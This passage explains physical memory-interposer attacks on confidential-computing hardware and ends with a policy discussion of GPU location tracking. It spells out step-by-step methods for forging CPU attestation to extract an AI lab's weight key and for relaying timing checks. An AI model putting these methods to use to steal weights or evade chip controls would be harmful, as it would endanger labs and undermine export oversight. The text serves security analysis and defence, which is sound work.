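P is the data, K is the key, E is the AES cipher and C is the ciphertext. T, the tweak, depends on the block's physical address, so identical blocks at different addresses have ciphertexts that look unrelated. But T never changes for a given address. As *TEE Anchor* explains, the same data at the same address therefore gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. This is called deterministic encryption.

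Repeated ciphertexts can reveal a secret to someone who doesn't have the key. Cryptographic code is usually "constant-time", meaning that its timing and the addresses it uses don't depend on the secret. Suppose such a program works through a secret one bit at a time and writes to the same address at every step. For a 0 it rewrites the value already there, and for a 1 it switches to the other of two values. Someone watching the memory bus sees these ciphertexts, shortened here to two characters:

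`7f → c2 → c2 → 7f → c2`

The ciphertext changed, stayed the same, then changed twice, so the secret is 1011. *Obelix* (2025) points out that constant-time code, the standard defence against many side channels, is particularly vulnerable to this one.

The other weakness is that the memory encryption doesn't guarantee freshness, which means that data read from memory is the latest version written. Suppose the lab's software keeps a list of valid access tokens in memory, and the lab deletes a token that a thief has copied. An attacker who recorded the old list's ciphertext can put it back at the same address. The CPU decrypts it correctly, and the stolen token works again. Adding an authentication tag to each block wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker could restore the old tag along with the old data, and the two would match.

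Intel's first SGX enclaves, on PCs, protected against both problems. They covered so little memory that the CPU could use a fresh number for every write. According to *Obelix*, this method doesn't scale to virtual machines with gigabytes of memory, so later designs dropped it.

### Four attacks in under a year

In 2020, researchers put the cost of equipment for tapping a memory bus at about $170,000. The attacks published since September 2025 cost far less:

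| Attack | Memory | Cost of parts | What the interposer does | Protection broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Records traffic | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects addresses | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Discards writes | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

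WireTap builds a dictionary of ciphertexts for values that often occur while an enclave signs something, then uses it to work out the signing key. The WireTap researchers extracted SGX attestation keys this way and tested them on four blockchain networks. They joined one of these, Secret Network's test network, with a forged report and received the secret seed that trusted members share. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers recommended that such networks restrict who can join as a trusted node.

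Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can use one address to change data that the CPU protects under the other. SecurityWeek reports that an earlier attack, BadRAM, did something similar to AMD's processors with $10 of equipment. Battering RAM gets past the defences introduced after BadRAM because its interposer behaves normally at first. The researchers say the interposer later turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

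Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, describes the two main results. On Intel processors, the researchers copied ciphertext from a victim's enclave into their own, which decrypted it. This worked only because both enclaves used the same memory key. On AMD processors, they recorded the encrypted launch measurement of an honest CVM and replayed it while starting a malicious one. The security coprocessor then attested to the malicious CVM as if it were the honest one.

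Keysight noted on 22 October 2025 that neither attack directly applied to DDR5 memory or TDX. Six days later, researchers from the WireTap team disclosed TEE.fail, which extended their attack to both.

### How TEE.fail extracts Intel's certification key

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in the poster *TEE.fail*, describe building their interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. Their outdated logic analyser could record traffic on only one memory channel, but Intel's TDX requires a server with at least 16 DDR5 channels. The researchers therefore worked out which addresses used that channel and changed the operating system to put the data they wanted there. They also kept flushing the CPU's caches, because data that stays in a cache never crosses the bus.

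The attack targeted a small Intel-signed enclave that holds the machine's Provisioning Certification Key. This key certifies the keys that sign the machine's SGX and TDX reports, so a verifier trusts any report whose chain of signatures leads back to it.

The enclave signs with ECDSA. For each signature, it picks a secret number k and multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by k. To save time, the code first makes a table of small multiples of that point, then processes k a few bits at a time. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries. The attacker builds a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts and checks which one appears at each step. A match with entry 11 means the four bits are 1011.

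Once the attacker knows all of k, simple arithmetic gives the private key d. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. For a message with hash h:

`s = (h + r·d) / k   mod n`
`d = (s·k − h) / r   mod n`

Apart from k, everything on the right of the second line is public, including the constant n. A single signature is therefore enough.

With the certification key, Chuang and colleagues could approve their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. It also describes a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements that passed at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate". A verifier that compares measurements with its own list would reject that report, but the attacker could just as easily sign a report containing the hashes on the list.

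Protecting this one enclave better wouldn't be enough. The researchers showed this by attacking Secret Network without the certification key. They took a private key from the network's own enclave and used it to obtain the master key that all its validators share.

Ciphertext hiding, a feature of AMD's Zen 5 processors, stops the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory. It doesn't cover the wires outside the CPU, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a CVM. Unmitigated Risk says that TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP, but the poster reports this only for Intel. The AMD result is still serious for a service such as the lab's, because an attacker needs a stolen TLS key for many of the relay attacks on attested connections.

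### How DDRop makes a write disappear

TEE.fail's interposer could only observe memory traffic, and it required the memory bus to run more slowly, which an alert customer might notice. DDR5 changed the format of memory commands, which makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. DDRop, from researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, runs at full speed and uses the bus's error handling.

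Each command to a DDR5 module includes a parity check, which reveals simple transmission errors. The interposer causes such an error during a write. The module discards the command and sends an alert, but the interposer blocks the alert. The CPU continues as if the write had succeeded, and the old data stays in memory.

An attacker who already controls the hypervisor and start-up firmware can turn this into control over a TDX machine's memory. TDX keeps each CVM's page tables, which map the CVM's addresses to physical memory, encrypted and under the control of Intel's TDX module. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, describe how to corrupt one:

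1. The attacker leaves carefully chosen ciphertext in an area of memory.
2. The hypervisor asks the TDX module to use that area for a new page table, belonging to a CVM that the attacker runs.
3. The module writes empty entries to the table, and the interposer discards those writes.
4. The CPU decrypts the old contents as valid entries, which let the attacker's CVM reach any physical address.

This attack works every time. Fabricked similarly kept a protective table on AMD systems from receiving its proper contents, but it used malicious firmware instead of an interposer.

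The attacker's next options depend on how the operator has configured TDX. In the default mode, logical integrity, the CPU doesn't attach a cryptographic tag to data in memory. In the optional cryptographic integrity mode, the CPU adds this tag, so data written with one CVM's key fails the check when the CPU reads it with another's.

| Result | Default mode | Cryptographic integrity mode |
|---|---|---|
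| Read another CVM's private memory | Shown | Not shown |
| Switch another CVM to debug mode | Shown | Not shown |
| Forge the launch measurement of the attacker's own CVM | Shown | Still possible |

To turn on debug mode, the attacker overwrites the part of the victim's control data that contains the debug setting. The attacker doesn't have the victim's key, so the new contents decrypt to random bits, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory in plaintext and restore the original ciphertext. The victim's attestation status doesn't change.

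The attacker starts a CVM with a backdoor, replaces its launch measurement with that of the lab's approved image, and requests a report, which the TDX module signs as usual. The stronger mode doesn't prevent this forgery because the attacker's CVM uses the same key for its page tables and control data.

Checking the boot registers as well probably wouldn't expose the fake. The CVM's software extends those registers as it starts, and the lab trusts their values only because the launch measurement covers the first code to run. Once that measurement is false, malicious code can put the expected hashes in the registers.

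De Meulemeester and colleagues also used DDRop to interfere with CVMs on AMD's processors, but they describe forged attestation only for TDX. The evidence that AMD attestation reports can be forged on DDR5 servers is therefore weaker, although Battering RAM had already forged them on DDR4.

### Reaching a GPU without opening it

None of these attacks touches the GPU, but the lab decides whether to release its weights partly on evidence from the CPU. Suppose an attacker has extracted a certification key from one Intel server, which could be a machine they bought themselves. The attacker can then get the key to the weights in four steps:

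1. On an ordinary computer, the attacker asks the lab's key server for the key and receives a nonce.
2. The attacker creates a key pair and signs a false TDX report with the lab's approved hashes. The free field contains a hash of the nonce and the new public key.
3. The attacker passes the nonce to a genuine H100 in another machine and collects its report.
4. Both reports pass, and the key server encrypts the key to the attacker's public key.

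Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the essential parts with dstack, Phala's software for running applications in TDX. They passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a GPU report from a different computer as their own. The notebook service and language model chat interface they were running had no TEE protection. NVIDIA's signature was genuine, and only the CPU's report was false.

A guarded data centre therefore doesn't fully protect the lab. The lab might rent every machine from a company it trusts, but if its key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, a key extracted from a server in somebody's garage would work too.

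DDRop could harm a GPU tenant more directly in TDX's default mode. The attacker could read the CVM's memory, which holds the weights before they go to the GPU and the session keys that the CVM and GPU share. The host can already see the ciphertext in the staging buffer, so the attacker could also use those keys to decrypt prompts and answers. This follows from how GPU-CC works, but the DDRop paper doesn't report testing it on a GPU.

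These experiments didn't break the GPU's own defences. Nobody used an interposer to read the memory inside a GPU's package, extract a GPU's attestation key or forge a GPU report, and the attack on dstack needed a real GPU to supply the report. The targets were Intel and AMD processors, so the results don't cover the NVIDIA CPUs in Vera Rubin racks. However, secure GPU memory doesn't do much to protect a lab's weights when they pass through the CPU's memory first.

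### The vendors' answer

Intel doesn't dispute the results. It says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data, as it had stated in a 2021 paper. It therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It took the same position on a possible replay attack reported by the security company Fortanix. TEE.fail extended the problem to Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but Intel and AMD still considered physical attacks out of scope.

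De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that customers use confidential computing to protect data "even from the cloud provider". Their attack needs one short visit to the server and then runs entirely in software. A technician or contractor could install the interposer, someone could plant it while the server was in transit, or a government could compel the operator to give access. KU Leuven (2025) warned that maintenance staff could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

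Chuang and colleagues also point out that vendors expect a data centre's operator to provide physical security, but many applications use TEEs specifically to avoid having to trust the operator. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, calls this the "physical-access gap", because an attestation report shows what code is running but not whether anyone controls access to the machine.

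As the vendors say, they documented this limit before these attacks. But the "UpToDate" label is easy to misread, because a server can have every available patch and still be vulnerable to anyone who can open it and install an interposer.

### What a hardware fix would cost

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption circuits, so a full fix needs new processors. Those processors would have to vary the tweak on every write to hide repetition. They would also need a replay-protected record of each block's latest version to detect old data.

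One way to protect memory from replay is to give each block a counter that increases with every write and include the counter in the block's encryption and tag. The counters can't all fit inside the CPU, so most are stored in main memory, where they also need protection from replay. A tree solves this by giving each group of counters its own counter, then grouping those counters in the same way until there is a single group, which stays inside the CPU.

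Suppose memory comes in 64-byte blocks and eight counters fit in one block. A protected area of 512 MB has about 8 million blocks and needs a tree with eight levels. A protected area of 1 TB has about 17 billion blocks and needs 12 levels, and the counters alone take up about 146 GB. In the worst case, the CPU has to check a counter at every level before it can trust a block. Caches would avoid most of these checks, but programs that access scattered memory addresses would still slow down.

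Chuang and colleagues report that when Intel moved SGX from PCs to servers, it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB but had to use weaker encryption. *TEE Anchor* adds that Intel discontinued the PC version partly because of its performance, and that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

Counters also have to be hard to forge. *Hello Again* (November 2026) studied PC flash chips that use protected counters to stop someone from restoring old firmware data. It found that some Winbond chips could leak the key that authenticates the counter. It also found a flaw in how AMD's platform used the counters, which allowed an attack even if the flash chip was sound. The work used an interposer on a laptop's mainboard, so it doesn't show whether server memory is vulnerable, but a server design could fail in the same way.

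Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon. That could hinder attacks on the chip itself, but it wouldn't affect a memory interposer, which sits outside the chip.

Some Intel customers can reduce the risk now by using cryptographic integrity mode, which Intel recommends against attacks like Battering RAM and offers on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores. The mode should also stop DDRop from tampering with other tenants' CVMs. It doesn't prevent TEE.fail, because an attacker who only reads memory traffic never triggers an integrity check. A lab could require the mode in its contract. It could also have its key server accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings, so that a key stolen from any other machine would be useless.

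## Can a verifier learn who holds a machine and where it is?

An ordinary attestation report doesn't show where a processor is, so a key server that accepts only processors in secure buildings needs another way to recognise them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines. Anyone with a suitable Intel server can run that firmware at home and get a report that looks as if it came from Google's cloud.

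Labs and their customers mostly need to know who controls a machine, so that they can rule out attackers who could fit an interposer, as in TEE.fail and DDRop. Governments also need to know which country it is in, so that they can check whether exported AI chips are still where the buyer said they would be.

### Five ways to vouch for the holder

An AMD processor normally signs its attestation reports with a key derived from a secret in the chip. A registered cloud provider can instead use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which AMD derives from a seed it keeps for that provider. The provider requests a VLEK for a particular processor, and AMD's certificate ties reports signed with that key to the provider. A lab that accepts only its own provider's VLEK will reject a report that a server elsewhere signs with its chip key.

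With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), a platform's owner or a delegate signs a statement that a platform with a certain identifier belongs to a named organisation (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, all of Intel, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, 2026). The verifier looks for the same identifier in the attestation evidence. Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking endorsements, but the lab must obtain the signer's root certificate separately and decide whether to trust it.

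*TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, applies the same idea to processors from several makers. For each CPU, an organisation signs an ordinary certificate containing the CPU's unique number. In tests, this added 5.2 milliseconds to verifying a TDX report.

In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) describe Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which they built on Google's cloud. DCEA adds a second report from the server's TPM, and the cloud provider certifies that TPM. Both reports cover the same startup, so their measurements have to agree. For a customer who rents a whole physical server, DCEA also measures the hypervisor, and the TPM's signing key works only if the expected hypervisor is running. The other schemes provide no such evidence about the hypervisor.

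The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project despite the shared name, relies on witnesses. Its members check that a processor is under a particular provider's control, then use a shared registry to link the processor's number to a location. This can help when an operator won't sign anything itself, but someone has to check every CPU. When *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared, human witnessing was the only level in operation, and the alliance planned others that would use DCEA and continuous monitoring.

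| Scheme | Who signs what | Trust needed beyond the chip maker | Processors | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | AMD certifies a signing key for one cloud provider | The provider | AMD SEV-SNP | Probably little, since it replaces another signature |
| POE | The owner or a delegate signs the platform's identifier and the owner's name | The owner and the signer | Intel SGX and TDX | Probably similar to TEE Anchor's |
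| TEE Anchor | An organisation signs the CPU's number | The organisation | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; Arm CCA in emulation | About 5 ms |
| DCEA | The provider certifies a TPM, which signs the startup measurements | The provider and the TPM | Intel TDX | About 300 ms for a virtual TPM, 550 ms for a physical one |
| Proof of Cloud | Alliance members sign a registry entry for a CPU and its location | The witnesses and a majority of members | CPUs with a unique number | A registry lookup, after slow registration |

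All five schemes cover CPUs, not accelerators. They still help a GPU tenant, because the physical attacks so far have compromised the CPU's attestation evidence.

### A stolen key from a machine outside the list

Suppose the lab's provider has signed certificates for CPUs 1001 to 1800. An attacker buys a server with CPU 7001, extracts its certification key and forges a TDX report containing all the lab's approved hashes. The key server then makes these checks:

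1. It follows the signatures to Intel's root key. They are valid, so the forgery passes ordinary attestation.
2. It reads the CPU's number from Intel's certificate for the stolen key. The number is 7001, and the attacker can't change it without breaking Intel's signature.
3. It looks for an ownership certificate for CPU 7001. The attacker can copy the public certificate for CPU 1001, but the numbers don't match, and the server refuses to release the key.

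The attacker now needs a key from one of the 800 listed machines, which is much harder to get than a key from an arbitrary Intel server. But a single visit to one of these machines would be enough, even before the provider installed it or after the provider sold it. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach add in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest data centre operator could remove an endorsed machine and keep using it elsewhere. The endorsement would remain valid until it expired or the provider updated its records.

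How quickly the provider can cancel an endorsement therefore matters. TEE Anchor has revocation lists, and checking one added less than a millisecond. POE has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to keep the period short. They also recommend a factory reset when a machine changes hands. The reset gives the machine a new identifier but doesn't cancel the old endorsement. Someone who had already copied the old key could probably keep using it with that endorsement until the endorsement expired or Intel revoked the key's certificate.

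DCEA is weaker against this attacker, because its security argument depends on nobody being able to forge the CPU's signature. An attacker with a stolen Intel key might rent a genuine machine in the provider's cloud, obtain a valid TPM report from it and forge a matching TDX report. Strict time limits might reveal the delay caused by sending messages between the two machines. Checking the CPU's number as well would be a more direct defence.

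### Trusting the operator again

Confidential computing was meant to remove the operator from the trusted computing base, but all these schemes still depend on someone's word about the building that houses the machine. A reader of *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* asked whether the conclusion was that TEEs don't work and customers should trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that today's TEEs fail when an attacker holds the machine, and that a large provider's custody addresses this weakness.

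The reply is right that the lab doesn't have to trust the hypervisor or every administrator with remote access, though it still has to trust the provider's guards and inventory. Rezabek and colleagues divide trust in the same way. They treat the provider's software as hostile but assume that the company won't physically attack its own servers, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain.

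That assumption is weaker when a government gives the order, because a provider under legal compulsion may not be free to protect its reputation. The United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. These letters demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. Demanding records differs greatly from ordering a provider to install an interposer, so the figure doesn't show that governments attack TEEs.

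Ownership certificates are most useful to a lab that trusts its cloud company and fears forged reports from elsewhere. They also help the lab's customers if those customers trust the cloud company more than the lab. The customers have no contract with the cloud company, and they can't tell from ordinary attestation whether the lab runs its service on the cloud company's machines or on a server in its own office. The certificates do little for anyone whose main adversary is the operator or a government with power over the operator.

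Using several operators doesn't solve this. If three companies run the same model, comparing their answers can expose one that cheats. But each company holds a copy of the lab's weights, so a thief could steal them from any of the three.

Some large providers already sign evidence of custody. Microsoft's certificates for its virtual TPMs show that a machine is running in Azure. Google also certifies its virtual TPMs. When *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared, Google's ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP reports had no signature linking them to its buildings, although work on a link was reportedly under way. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach think the lasting solution is hardware that depends less on any one party, perhaps with root keys from PUFs. One project to build a signing chip of this kind is expected to take four years.

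### Measuring distance with a clock

An ownership certificate can name a company without showing where its machine is. To test a location, a verifier can use a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

`maximum distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time / 2`

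A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China, whose nearest point is about twice as far away, but it doesn't distinguish Singapore from Malaysia. If the landmark is in Hanoi, less than 200 km from the Chinese border, the reply would have to arrive in under 2 milliseconds to rule out China.

Indirect cable routes and router delays usually make a chip look farther away than it is, and an operator can deliberately add more delay. These delays can't make a distant chip look close, but they mean that a slow reply doesn't show where the chip is. A verifier can narrow the area by drawing a circle around each of several landmarks and keeping the overlap. A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, whose signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, by widening the 1,000 km limit to 1,500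 km.

### Relays, slow signatures and stolen keys

Suppose a smuggler moves a GPU to Shenzhen and leaves a small computer in Singapore to forward the landmark's messages. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so the round trip over fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds and exceeds a 10-millisecond limit.

The calculation works only if the chip responds quickly. A virtual TPM that takes 300 milliseconds to sign would give a maximum distance of 30,000 km, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but an attacker who had copied the key to a faster computer could then reply from farther away without being detected. A better design would have the chip sign and agree on a temporary key with the verifier before the timed exchange. The timed reply could then be a short authentication tag, which takes far less time to compute.

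A stolen attestation key defeats even this design. The computer in Singapore could use the key to answer in under a millisecond while the GPU worked in Shenzhen. Nobody has publicly extracted such a key from an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, but a smuggler who has the chip can keep trying for as long as it takes.

The smuggler can also disconnect the GPU so that it stops responding. The verifier then can't tell smuggling from a hardware failure or a cancelled contract. Someone would have to visit the site to find out.

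### What Congress and NVIDIA propose

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are. The draft would allow facility inspections, company attestations, or location signals from the chips. A company attestation here seems to mean a company's own statement, which is much weaker evidence than a report signed by a chip. On 12 November 2026, senators were considering this bill and two others on chip security for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

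The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had opposed the bill in March, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could do it. They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm it.

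NVIDIA's own actions are better evidence that some form of tracking is feasible. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The company says the tool verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The tool uses server data and communication delays to judge whether a GPU is at an authorised site, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

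NVIDIA didn't say in its announcement whether the GPU itself signs the timed reply. If it doesn't, and ordinary software on the server sends it, a customer who wants to hide a chip could alter the reply, because the customer controls the server and its network. The tool would then mostly help honest companies keep track of their stock. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

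### The argument over smuggling and sales

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Huang believed the smuggling happened after NVIDIA had sold the chips to computer makers, which built them into systems for other companies (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

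If the smuggling happens that far down the supply chain, it strengthens the case for checks tied to the chip, because a chip keeps its identity key through every resale, while a sales contract binds only the first buyer. However, the new requirement covers only one group of cloud companies, and a buyer who plans to smuggle chips has an incentive to stay outside that group.

Location checks can't show who is using a chip. In an opening statement printed in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those GPUs would pass every distance test. To prevent such use, cloud companies have to check their customers, and NVIDIA says it is applying the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide.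 Huang told the senators that NVIDIA had difficulty identifying the end users because "they're not my customers".

Tracking also creates a privacy problem. A permanent identifier lets anyone who receives a machine's reports recognise it again, a risk Bronk and colleagues warn about for POE. If the reports also included locations, the verifier could map a company's data centres. Verifiers could collect less by recording only whether a chip was inside a permitted region. Rezabek and colleagues suggest something similar for DCEA, where the comparison can run inside the confidential virtual machine and output only a yes or no.

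Foreign buyers may also suspect that a chip able to report its location could contain a hidden off switch. A location check needs only a signed reply, so it can be built without an off switch. But outsiders can't inspect all of NVIDIA's software, and the company can already stop a GPU from passing attestation by revoking its certificate. Publishing the code for the location check, with a build that others can reproduce, would give buyers better grounds for trust than a promise that the check contains no off switch.

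NVIDIA could lose sales over these concerns. Huang told the committee that not every customer or country would necessarily accept Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free, so price is not an obstacle. A buyer who objects to being tracked could choose another supplier's chips, if comparable ones are available. A law requiring all American chip makers to provide tracking would stop them from competing to offer the least of it, but it wouldn't bind foreign rivals.
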